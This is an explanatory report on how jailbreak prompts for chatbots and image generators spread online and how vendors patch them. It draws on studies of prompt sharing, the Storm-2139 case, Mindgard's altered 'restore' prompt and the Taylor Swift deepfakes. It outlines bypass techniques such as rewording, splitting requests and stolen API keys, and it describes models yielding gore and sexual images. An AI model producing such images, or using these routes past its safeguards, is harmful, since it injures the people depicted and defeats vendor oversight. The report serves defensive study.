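# Jailbreak prompts on social media and who must patch them

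## What is a jailbreak prompt, and what does it mean to patch one?

A jailbreak prompt is an input that someone writes or reuses to make an AI model produce what its safeguards should block. A safeguard is anything that stops such output, such as training the model to refuse requests or suspending a user's account. A bypass is any way past a safeguard, and a jailbreak prompt is a deliberate bypass. The model may be a chatbot, which answers in text, or an image generator, which makes a picture from a written description, sometimes with a photograph attached. The vendor, the company that builds or operates the model, decides what to forbid. OpenAI, for example, tests its image generator with requests for sexual content, gore, hate, extremism and self-harm, among other categories.

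People post jailbreak prompts on social networks, forums and messaging services, and others copy and adapt them. To patch the weakness, the vendor tries to change the model or its safeguards so that the prompt stops working. Small error rates matter because the volumes are so large. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week across the company's products, so a safeguard that failed on one image in a million would fail 4,000 times a week.

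### From prompt to picture

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a gory picture of a living politician. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for one version of its image generator, a language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policy and can refuse it. This check happens before the picture exists, so it can miss innocent wording that leads to a forbidden picture. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reports in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that filters of this type also do badly when users break a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts.

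In some products a language model then rewrites the request before the image model draws anything, and this can work as a safeguard. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which covers the previous version, reports a test using prompts designed to elicit forbidden pictures. The standard mode drew a forbidden picture 22.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the "thinking" mode, which OpenAI trained to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* describes similar behavior in Google's Nano Banana Pro, which alters prompts to give milder pictures, whereas ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 tends either to block a request or to let it through unchanged. Neither did well on the benchmark that XSafeAI used, with safe rates of 52% and 40% respectively. Rewriting helps only if the language model recognizes what the user wants, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that models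 which refuse a direct request may still comply when the user rephrases it or sets it in another context.

The image model is a weak barrier on its own. OpenAI filters the model's training data, including for explicit material, but a model that has learned to draw faces and blood can combine the two. The image model is also not always a separate component. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded in the chat model itself, so the distinction between "language model" and "image model" is partly just a convenient way to describe the system.

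OpenAI's next layer is a monitor, another AI model that checks the text and any uploaded photograph, then checks the finished picture before it reaches the user. The final check is valuable because it works regardless of how the prompt was worded. But it can only detect what is visible in the picture, which doesn't include whether the person shown consented.

The last measure is account enforcement. In its section on biological misuse, OpenAI describes reviewing conversations after the fact and suspending some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. Suspension may stop a user from making more pictures, but it doesn't prevent the first one, and the user can try to open another account.

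On OpenAI's adversarial prompts for Images 2.5, the main model produced a safe picture 77.0% of the time, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and the user received a forbidden picture in 1.09% of cases. Version 2.0 let through forbidden pictures in 1.64% of cases, but the difference is not statistically significant. Safety depended far more on blocking when the prompts sought sexual images, with 89.1% blocked and only 10.4% leading to a safe picture.

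### When layers fail together

The case for stacking safeguards is that their miss rates multiply if their errors are independent. With three such layers that each miss 10% of forbidden requests, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 100 of every 100,000 forbidden requests.

Now suppose that one framing misleads all three layers, so that they all miss the same requests. Then 10% get through, or 10,000 of the 100,000, and the second and third layers add no protection. In an intermediate case, where the second and third layers each catch half of what reaches them, the share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the figure for independent layers.

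OpenAI published numbers for Images 2.0 that allow a rough check of whether two layers of safeguards fail independently. Of 685 forbidden pictures that the standard mode drew, the image check alone would have missed 12.7% and the prompt check alone 22.8%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 2.9%, or about 20 pictures. They actually both missed 27, or 3.9%. For thinking mode, the same calculation predicts 12.0%, and the actual rate was 12.5%. The two layers therefore fail together only a little more often than they would if their errors were independent.

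That result holds for a fixed list of test prompts. The prompts that circulate on social media are not a representative sample, because people post the ones that worked. A prompt that reaches thousands of users has already got past every layer at least once. The relevant figure for those users is that prompt's own success rate, which may be far above 1%.

### Jailbreaks, accidents and permitted output

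A harmless prompt can produce shocking or forbidden pictures without being a jailbreak. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, reported disturbing pictures that followed an ordinary request to "restore" an image. A user who gets such a picture may have found a bypass by accident. Someone who reads about it and types the same words to get a forbidden picture is using a jailbreak prompt. The vendor needs the same patch for both, but has no good reason to suspend the first user's account.

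In other cases the product permits the output, so there is nothing to bypass. In October 2026 the Guardian tested whether chatbots would remove the hijab from an AI-generated image of a woman. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) summarizes the results. ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, complied with a plain request. Google's Gemini refused, then produced a picture without the hijab when the testers described what they wanted differently. The testers got past a safeguard in Gemini, but none was visible in the other two. The vendors declined to comment, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI allows this edit or its filters missed it. A patch can fix a missed request, but blocking a permitted one requires a change of policy.

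A similar argument, with much larger consequences, broke out over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government put export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a borderline bypass that exposed only routine defensive work. Willison (2026) cites the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who says the supposed jailbreak was an ordinary request to fix code. Both descriptions can be right. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests it believes are harmless, as a margin of safety, so an ordinary request that gets through can still count as a bypass.

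### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into that margin of safety, narrow if it unlocks a specific harmful behavior, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of such behaviors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, define a universal jailbreak similarly, as one that works consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes it as a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information, rather than a single instance of a model writing something toxic.

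Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks models in cooperation with their vendors. His team had broken every model it tried, but the time this took varied widely. One model took about 10 minutes to break with an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Within a single model, requests about biological misuse took around five hours to unlock and other harmful requests around 10 minutes. Davies credits the gains to targeted spending by companies rather than to smarter models, and he admits that hours of work are a rough measure. His evidence is about text, but it explains how a vendor can truthfully report strong safeguards in the same week that social media fills with examples of those safeguards failing, because the report and the examples may concern different categories of request.

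Anthropic rates narrow jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. That reasoning is reasonable for cyberattacks, which take many different steps, but works poorly for images. A prompt that only produces sexual pictures of real people is extremely narrow, but it still gives an abuser everything they wanted.

### What a patch changes

To patch ordinary software, a programmer finds the faulty code, corrects it and sends out an update. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) observes that the change is often small, whereas many of the best-known flaws in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have worked for over a decade on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an image classifier, and have made little progress. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, attributes the difference to models being shaped by data rather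 than by a programmer's logic. As a result, there is no single line of code to correct, and a flaw can be hard to pin down and easy to exploit.

The vendor has to patch a jailbreak indirectly. It can train the model on examples of the attack until it refuses them, or leave the model alone and train a classifier, a smaller model that labels prompts or outputs as allowed or forbidden. Researchers are also trying to alter a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *PatchBench* (2026) supports that work with a collection of verified failures, each pairing a prompt with the harmful answer a particular model gave, so that researchers can repair one failure and check what else the repair affected. NVIDIA argues that the model is not at fault, because it applies its parameters as trained, and that the failure belongs to the surrounding application, which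 did not catch the hostile query. Classifiers are an attractive place to put a patch even if one accepts only part of that view.

Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a patch of this type. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. That figure covers only the reported technique, and the classifier may not block a variant, meaning a reworded prompt that exploits the same weakness.

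People disagree about whether a patch can block more than the reported wording of a jailbreak. Google has said it prefers not to run disclosure programs for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 episode supports them on speed, since Anthropic had its classifier ready in under three weeks, but it provides no evidence about whether the patch also blocks variants of the reported prompt.

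The vendor of a hosted model, which users reach over the internet, has one advantage over a software company. It doesn't have to wait for anyone to install an update, because a change on its own servers reaches every user at once. Anthropic could even suspend Fable 5 worldwide on the day the government's order arrived.

None of this works for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The vendor can publish a safer version, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. As Davies points out, people who have the weights can remove the guardrails, and they need little skill with prompts to do it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo refusal training. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

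### The people and companies involved

The finder of a jailbreak prompt, the person who discovers that it works, may report it to the vendor if the vendor has a channel for reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel. The finder can also use FLARE-AI, a reporting tool described in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, to send one standardized report to developers, government agencies, incident databases and the sites that host models for download.

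The finder may instead post the prompt. Sharers then pass it on, often without having discovered anything themselves, and users run it. The host platform is the social network, forum or messaging service that carries the prompt or the resulting picture. Usually the platform doesn't control the model and the vendor doesn't control the posts, although one company can own both the platform and the model.

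The person depicted may have had no dealings with any of these parties. The Guardian ran its hijab test after a French member of parliament posted on X a picture of a real Muslim woman crossing a street, altered to show her hair and arms uncovered. Nobody has established which software altered the picture, or whether he did it by hand, so it is unclear which vendor, if any, she could complain to. Regulators can put pressure on both vendors and host platforms, but under different laws, and a vendor's duty to fix its model is separate from a platform's duty to take down a post.

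## Who shares jailbreak prompts, and how fast do they spread?

Most accounts that post a jailbreak prompt do so only once, while a small number keep posting for months. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence, having tracked jailbreak prompts from site to site over ChatGPT's first year. It covers text prompts for chatbots that are now several generations old, so its figures describe how people shared prompts in 2023 rather than how well such prompts work today.

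### Counting prompts in ChatGPT's first year

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers (user groups) on the messaging service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites, and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of the prompts, or 9.3%, as jailbreaks.

The researchers identified jailbreak prompts mostly by the posters' own labels. For example, they took prompts tagged "Jailbreak" on the general ChatGPT forum and every prompt on r/ChatGPTJailbreak. They picked out the jailbreaks themselves only in the two datasets. As a check, three people independently labeled a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones. They almost always agreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement, so people can recognize a jailbreak prompt. But the check doesn't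 measure how many jailbreaks went untagged, and a tag doesn't prove that a prompt worked.

The researchers then looked for near-copies by comparing every pair of prompts by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, which kept about 0.5% of all possible pairs, and ran an algorithm that finds clusters with many links inside and few links outside. This produced 131 groups of prompts, which the paper calls "communities". The method is good at catching lightly edited copies, but it would miss a variant that keeps the underlying trick and rewrites everything else, so the real families of related prompts are probably larger than these groups.

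### Amateurs and regulars

Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that posted at least one jailbreak prompt. Of these, 632 (79%) posted only one, and the researchers conclude that most sharers are amateurs. Another 28 accounts worked on jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. If those prompts don't overlap, 3.5% of the accounts supplied about 18% of the total. The most active account refined and shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, adapting them to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Because one person can hold several accounts, an even smaller share of people may be responsible for these prompts.

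Writing a jailbreak prompt may take skill that sharing one doesn't. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary users could write one. Its 92 participants, recruited through social media and word of mouth, had all used ChatGPT before. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below on a 10-point scale (the "novices") and half at 6 or above (the "experts"). The researchers split each half into two groups of 23, and only one of the two could use ChatGPT to help write prompts. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked. Human raters scored the answers by how much detail they contained.

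Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the story, and all 39 failed. Novices often succeeded later with prompts of their own, including a type missing from the 448 jailbreak prompts the researchers collected online, but some never succeeded. The experts generally scored higher, and 41 of them imitated prompts already in circulation, often reusing the same keywords. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12), although with 46 people in each group the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

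A beginner with some patience could get past GPT-3.5's safeguards, but the study covers only one fairly mild task on one old model, and 64% of the participants were between 18 and 25. Participants also rated their own expertise, which makes the comparison between novices and experts less reliable than it looks.

Some newer models are much harder to break. Davies and his team needed hours to get past the safeguards on requests about biological misuse, and a beginner would presumably give up long before that. Where safeguards get stronger, fewer people can write a working prompt, and everyone else has to copy from those who can.

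People who copy jailbreak prompts also no longer have to adapt them themselves. Yu and colleagues built a program in which one AI model repeatedly reworded a failed prompt while another scored the resulting answers. It got 729 of 766 failed prompts from the user study to work within 100 rounds each. This test was again on GPT-3.5, but it suggests that one person sharing prompts could produce variants much faster than the hobbyists of 2023 did.

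### From Discord and Reddit to everywhere else

In Shen and colleagues' data, jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord. The earliest large group of prompts, built around "Do Anything Now", first appeared on one Reddit forum on January 8, 2023. Variants began to appear on other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. Prompts tended to reach prompt-sharing websites last, on average 23 days after the first post on Reddit or Discord.

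One group of prompts, which the researchers named "Anarchy", spread far more slowly. These prompts, which push a chatbot toward unethical answers, took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay appears to have been deliberate, since the people sharing them on Discord explicitly asked others not to post them on public platforms, to avoid detection.

The researchers could observe this secrecy only because they had found the Discord servers through a public directory. Their data exclude prompts that stayed in private chats. The 23-day average therefore describes only prompts that became public, and it would be longer if it included those that their owners kept hidden.

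Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreak prompts, but from September, websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute the shift to sites such as FlowGPT, where users began to offer jailbreak prompts packaged with a model as a service. Visitors could then talk to a jailbroken chatbot without copying a prompt, and Reddit and Discord were used more to advertise these chatbots.

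Most prompts didn't spread far. About nine in ten of the 131 groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups reached an average of two sources, through two accounts, over 42 days. The 11 largest groups reached an average of seven sources, through 24 accounts, over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts were the ones that spread.

Their own tests give this explanation only weak support. They wrote 30 forbidden questions in each of 13 categories, such as fraud and hate speech, and combined them with five prompts from each of the 11 large groups, asking every question five times. GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the time with these prompts and 41.0% of the time without them. With a random sample of 129 prompts from the smaller groups, it answered 64.4% of the time. If obscure prompts worked nearly as often as famous ones, popularity must also have depended on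 other things, perhaps timing or who posted the prompt. *JailbreaksOverTime*, a 2025 paper on detecting jailbreaks, treats net votes on the website JailbreakChat as a signal of a prompt's success over time, but a vendor that looked only at the most popular prompts would miss many effective ones.

Some effective prompts also stayed online for a long time. Five succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. A prompt can stay online after it stops working, so the researchers also tested three successive versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the large groups succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and only 10.3% on the November version. OpenAI evidently changed something between June and November, after some of the prompts had been public for months. Slight rewording could bypass much of the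 change, raising the best prompt's success rate on the November version from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

### Why people do it

Curiosity is probably the most common motive for trying a jailbreak, though not necessarily for posting one. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. In the summer of 2024, 28% said they had tried to make the chatbot produce something it had refused. Many of the others had never been refused. Of the 351 people who had been, 231 (about two thirds) tried to get around the refusal.

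Survey participants who had jailbroken a chatbot gave three reasons about equally often: exploring what it could do (129 people), entertainment (121) and getting specific information (120). Some gave more than one. One participant was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. Grosse and Ebert count all of this as jailbreaking, a broad definition that includes anyone who argued with a mistaken refusal. Their survey doesn't establish how many people used a prompt from social media, but it suggests that a working prompt would appeal to many people who mean no harm.

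People who regularly share prompts can also gain status, even if nobody pays them. Graphika, a company that analyzes online networks, studied communities on Reddit, 4chan and Discord that build chatbot characters, including some designed to encourage self-harm or eating disorders. According to the news site CyberScoop, technically skilled members of these communities exchange customized models, discuss jailbreaking and hold events to create the "best" chatbot. One page that Graphika found ranked AI models by how readily they produce sexual or disturbing content, among other features.

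Other people who share jailbreaks describe their work as research. *Blind Compliance* (2026), a paper about how one jailbreak manipulates a chatbot, names the jailbreak's creator because he publicly takes credit for it and calls his work jailbreaking research. A person can want to expose a weakness and also enjoy the attention, and the prompt works the same way for anyone who copies it, whatever the sharer's motive.

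### Selling access to a bypassed image generator

Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 involves both money and sexual images. Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, at first without knowing the defendants' names. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reports that at least three of the ten original defendants were alleged to be providers of the hacking service, while the others appeared to be customers. An amended complaint later identified developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the case, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

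Microsoft alleges that the group first got hold of API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid service. The keys gave it access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, including the image generator DALL-E. The news site The Record quotes Microsoft as saying that the group collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources. In its proposed amended complaint, Microsoft also alleges that the defendants developed tools specifically to get past the safeguards.

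The group then sold this access to others. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network of creators, providers and end users, in which buyers also received detailed instructions for generating forbidden content. That content included sexual images of celebrities made or shared without their consent. Microsoft left the images and prompts out of its court filings to keep them from circulating further.

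Customers of such a service don't need to find a working prompt, write a variant or even open an account. The stolen keys also weaken account enforcement, because the account Microsoft can suspend belongs to the theft victim. Storm-2139 therefore differs from the amateurs in Shen and colleagues' data, most of whom posted a single prompt publicly.

The lawsuit disrupted the group. A court order let Microsoft seize a website connected to the scheme, and The Record reports that some members then blamed one another while others published personal details about Microsoft's lawyers. By February 2025 Microsoft was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the US and elsewhere. These remain allegations by Microsoft alone, and they don't include the number of customers or how many images those customers made.

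### The venues in 2025 and 2026

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, repeated part of the 2023 exercise with newer models. Between January and May 2025, their software monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub (a site where programmers share code), X and specialized security forums. After removing duplicates, they had 198 distinct prompts:

| Venue | Prompts | Share | Success rate in tests |
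|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 43% | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 | 31% | 2.1% |
| GitHub | 36 | 18% | 1.3% |
| Security forums | 15 | 8% | 1.7% |

The success rates are far below the 68.5% that Shen and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5. Better safeguards probably explain some of the gap, but the two studies also measured different things. Gasmi and colleagues put every prompt through 71 automatic alterations, some of them crude, and averaged the results over nine commercial models, so a prompt that worked well as posted could still score badly. They also report success rates of 11% to 17% in a separate analysis of 22,152 tests, and don't reconcile those figures with the 2% average. The ranking of venues is more useful than the percentages, though the differences between venues are small.

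The study also can't update the figure of 23 days. Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to follow prompts over time, but the published results are a single snapshot. They cover English-language public forums and leave out prompt-sharing websites like those that dominated in late 2023, so Discord's lead doesn't prove that people moved back there from the websites.

The software monitored X but collected none of the 198 prompts there. A 2026 report by Open Measures, a company that tracks activity across online platforms, may explain why. Its author, Ryan Aliapoulios, told IT Brew (*Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*) that jailbreaking has grown from a niche hobby into an ecosystem that uses different platforms for different tasks. People discover techniques on 4chan, an anonymous message board, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram,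 a messaging service. Aliapoulios thinks X serves mainly for promotion, because posts there often link to Discord and other places where people work on techniques, but he describes this as his own interpretation rather than a result from data.

Companies that sell security monitoring report a similar spread of venues. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens lists, for July 2025 to July 2026, forums, GitHub, Telegram channels, direct messages and marketplace-style conversations. She also says many of the early prompts in circulation didn't work, which is especially credible because these companies have a commercial interest in making the threat look large.

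Venues can also shift quickly when a platform intervenes. After Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that displaced members were filling up Discord servers.

Claims of a bypass can now appear within a day of a model's release. *Flash Report*, from ZeroFox, another security company, describes a Russian-speaking user of a criminal forum who claimed on June 10, 2026, the day after Claude Fable 5's release, that he had bypassed the model's restrictions on computer security topics. He posted a demonstration and the complete jailbreak file. ZeroFox doesn't report testing it, so the only evidence for the claim comes from him. A user of a second forum said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram channels and bots, but ZeroFox found no Telegram offers for Fable 5.

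All of these counts and dates concern chatbots. For image generators, *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) reports that online communities frequently share bypasses that people without expertise can use, but gives no rate of spread. Image prompts may spread faster than text prompts because the poster can attach the picture as proof that the prompt works, and viewers can judge it at a glance. The picture may also attract people who were not looking for a jailbreak. But a prompt that depends on a particular uploaded photograph may be harder to copy.

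### From posts to uses

Shen et al. and Gasmi et al. counted posts. They did not measure how many people ran each prompt, how many forbidden outputs they obtained or how much harm followed. Grosse and Ebert came closer to measuring use, but they asked only whether people had ever tried to get round a refusal. The vendor is best placed to count uses because its servers receive every request, including those from users who found the prompt in a private chat.

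Harm per prompt is harder to measure than use. A thousand curious people might run a prompt and delete the results, while one person might use it to make a single sexual picture of a classmate and send it to the whole school. A count of uses would rank the first case far above the second. Private channels add to the uncertainty. *Blind Compliance* notes that jailbreaks circulate widely within jailbreaking communities but are little studied outside them, and the "Anarchy" prompts suggest that some sharers try to keep outsiders from studying them.

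This invented example, used in place of real figures, shows why vendors should care about the exposure window, the time between a bypass becoming public and a patch that stops it. Suppose people use a new jailbreak prompt 100 times on the first day and daily use doubles after that. The total after *n* days is 100 × (2ⁿ − 1), so a patch after five days comes after 3,100 uses, while a patch after 10 days comes after 102,300, which is 33 times as many. Under this kind of growth, each day of delay slightly more than doubles the total.

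Real growth levels off, because a prompt runs out of interested people and newer prompts compete with it. Suppose instead that daily use stops growing on the fifth day and stays at 1,600:

| Patch after | Total uses if doubling continues | Total uses if growth stops on day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| 10 days | 102,300 | 11,100 |
| 15 days | 3,276,700 | 19,100 |

The figures in the second column soon become absurd for most prompts. In the third column, patching after 10 days instead of 5 still makes the total 3.6 times as large. A vendor therefore gains most by acting while use of a prompt is still climbing. The average lag of 23 days in 2023 suggests that watching Reddit and Discord could help a vendor find prompts before they reach the websites.

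The start of the window is harder to determine than the formula makes it look. The "Anarchy" prompts circulated on Discord for more than three months before they reached the wider web. If the window opens when a prompt becomes widely public, the calculation leaves out everything Discord users did with it before then.

Slow prompts can also do more damage than fast ones. A prompt that people use 100 times a day, with no growth, reaches 24,000 uses in 240 days. That is nearly eight times the total for the doubling prompt that the vendor patched on day 5. A monitoring system that detects sudden spikes would never flag it.

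## What happens when an image generator bypass goes viral?

In two well-known cases, the vendor strengthened its safeguards soon after journalists got involved, but people could still get disturbing or forbidden pictures. One case began in 2026 as a joke about restoring photographs with ChatGPT. The other involved sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, made in January 2024, apparently with Microsoft's image generator.

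### A joke about a missing photograph

By early June 2026, people on X were asking ChatGPT to restore a photograph they hadn't attached. ChatGPT sometimes invented a picture instead of saying that the photograph was missing. TechNews' *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026), a report from Taiwan, describes the images users shared as grotesque and surreal, including one of a naked man with the head of a fish.

Gangwar credits the discovery to a post on X by Kris Kashtanova. When Gangwar tried the prompt, ChatGPT at first replied that nothing was attached, and it produced pictures only after Gangwar tried a different approach. Gemini's pictures were mostly strange but harmless, except for one that Gangwar thought bordered on illegal and declined to publish. Anyone else who tried the prompt as a joke risked getting a similar picture.

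### How the joke became a jailbreak prompt

Mindgard, a British AI security company, found that changing a word or two turned the joke into a jailbreak prompt. A BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline, describes some of the pictures ChatGPT produced. One showed a dead young woman covered in blood, and another a frightened young woman tied up and gagged. Others contained nudity and sexual posing. All the people in them were invented adults. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the bypass, said the pictures left him "shaken, and in tears".

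OpenAI's policies prohibit sexual violence, and its rules for ChatGPT also exclude extreme gore, except in contexts such as news, history and art. That exception may help explain why the check on finished pictures let some of these images through. A check that blocked every wounded body would also block a legitimate picture of a battlefield, so the result has to depend on the apparent context, and photo restoration is an innocent one. This is only a guess, because OpenAI didn't explain in its statement to the BBC which of its safeguards failed.

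Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its page for prospective customers, *Offensive Security for AI Systems & Agents*, advertises more than 175 publicly disclosed AI vulnerabilities. But the basic finding has support beyond the company's word. The BBC saw some of the pictures and how the researchers had prompted ChatGPT, and OpenAI responded by adding safeguards rather than disputing the result.

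Some of Mindgard's other claims are weaker. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC that the prompt looked "perfectly innocent" and that ChatGPT had produced gory and sexual pictures of "its own volition". But Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published on July 14, shows that the altered prompt also encouraged the model to disregard its usual limits, although the researchers never named a subject. The July account also gives no success rate, so an outsider can't tell whether the altered prompt worked on most attempts or on one in fifty.

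Mindgard also blames the training data. Nightingale wrote that the dead woman in one picture "is based on someone", or on a compilation of murdered women, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). The picture doesn't prove this, because an image model can combine things it learned separately. The data may include photographs of real victims, but someone would have to examine it to find out.

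### The order of events

Journalists and Mindgard disagree about some of the dates. The most likely order is this:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February | Mindgard describes a separate bypass that produced nude pictures with public figures' faces | Malwarebytes |
| Early May | Mindgard tests the joke prompt and finds the harmful alteration | Mindgard |
| May | Mindgard reports its findings to OpenAI and gets an automated reply | BBC, on MyJoyOnline |
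| Before the BBC's inquiry | OpenAI apparently tries to block the prompt, and Mindgard gets around the block | Mindgard's belief, on MyJoyOnline |
| By June 8 | Technology sites report the joke | Gangwar; TechNews |
| By June 18 | The BBC contacts OpenAI, which adds further safeguards; Mindgard publishes its findings | BBC, on MyJoyOnline |
| July 14 | Mindgard says it is still waiting for a satisfactory fix | Mindgard |

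Mindgard says it tested a prompt that was already viral in early May, but Gangwar treated the joke as a new discovery on June 8. The prompt may have circulated for a month before Kashtanova's post brought it to a larger audience, or Mindgard may have misremembered when it ran its first tests. The BBC also reports that Mindgard messaged OpenAI in May, which supports the earlier date, although the BBC may have got that date from Mindgard.

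Mindgard had published its findings by June 18, although Malwarebytes gives the date as June 22. A user named dijksterhuis had linked to Mindgard's post, *ChatGPT Spontaneously Generates Sexual Violence and Hardcore Snuff Imagery*, on the forum Hacker News by June 18.

OpenAI therefore had a private warning well before the press coverage. If it added the further safeguards around June 18, it did so 18 to 48 days after Mindgard's report, depending on when in May Mindgard sent it. It may have acted sooner, since Mindgard believes OpenAI tried to block the prompt before the BBC got in touch. OpenAI didn't confirm this in its statement to the BBC, saying only that it had investigated the "trend" and introduced additional safeguards against "this type of prompt".

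Mindgard told the BBC that, even with those safeguards, further small changes to the joke prompt produced concerning pictures. Graphic Online, which also carried the BBC's report, published a redacted picture that Mindgard had made after OpenAI said it had addressed the prompt. Mindgard also showed the BBC a new deepfake, a fake picture of a real person, made with a separate bypass it had described in February. OpenAI said it had fixed that earlier problem, but Mindgard then found another approach that worked.

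In July, Mindgard reported that a follow-up test had again succeeded with only minor changes to the prompt. It concluded that OpenAI had probably added a simple classifier without changing how the image model behaves. That is plausible, but Mindgard could see only the images, and a partly successful attempt to retrain the model could produce the same results as a classifier that misses a few variants.

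OpenAI may also have been working on the original mistake. Adepu reports in *ChatGPT Investigated After Researchers Claim Simple Prompt Generated Explicit AI Images* that the company wanted ChatGPT to ask for a missing photograph instead of inventing one. This would end the joke and probably annoy nobody, since people who really want a photograph restored would be glad to know the upload failed. But it wouldn't train the image model to avoid producing prohibited images.

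The exposure window is hard to measure here because people shared the harmless prompt publicly while the BBC withheld the harmful wording. But the prompts differed by only a word or two, and many people were experimenting with the public version. Suppose one user in 1,000 makes the harmful change. Among 100 users, the chance that somebody finds it is about 10%. Among 10,000, about ten should find it, and the chance that nobody does is less than one in 20,000. A vendor that learns of a harmful variant therefore has reason to patch it quickly when the original is popular, even if nobody has published the variant.

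According to Mindgard, the bypass still worked on July 14, at least 36 days after the joke reached the technology press. The company also got the prompt to work on other vendors' models, including Grok, though Grok repeatedly refused it when the reporter for Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) tried it. One vendor's patch can't protect users of other vendors' models. In October, the AI security company White Circle found that current OpenAI and Google image models could still be made to produce nudity.

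### Taylor Swift and Microsoft Designer

The Swift pictures came from people who wanted to sexualize real women. In January 2024 the news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members recommended Microsoft Designer, an image generator, and shared ways past its filters. The New York Times later reported that Graphika had traced the pictures to 4chan, where users had made a game of using Designer and similar tools to make lewd pictures of famous women. Both accounts could be true, because people can easily share pictures and techniques between the two sites.

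The pictures then spread to X. The Verge reported that one post drew more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours before X suspended the account that posted it.

Microsoft strengthened its prompt filters within days, and 404 Media found that the techniques it had seen in the groups no longer worked. Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the explicit pictures and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content. It never confirmed the link to Designer, which therefore depends on what journalists and researchers saw in the groups. Microsoft's denial doesn't rule out that Designer could have made the pictures, because innocent wording can get past a filter that is working as designed.

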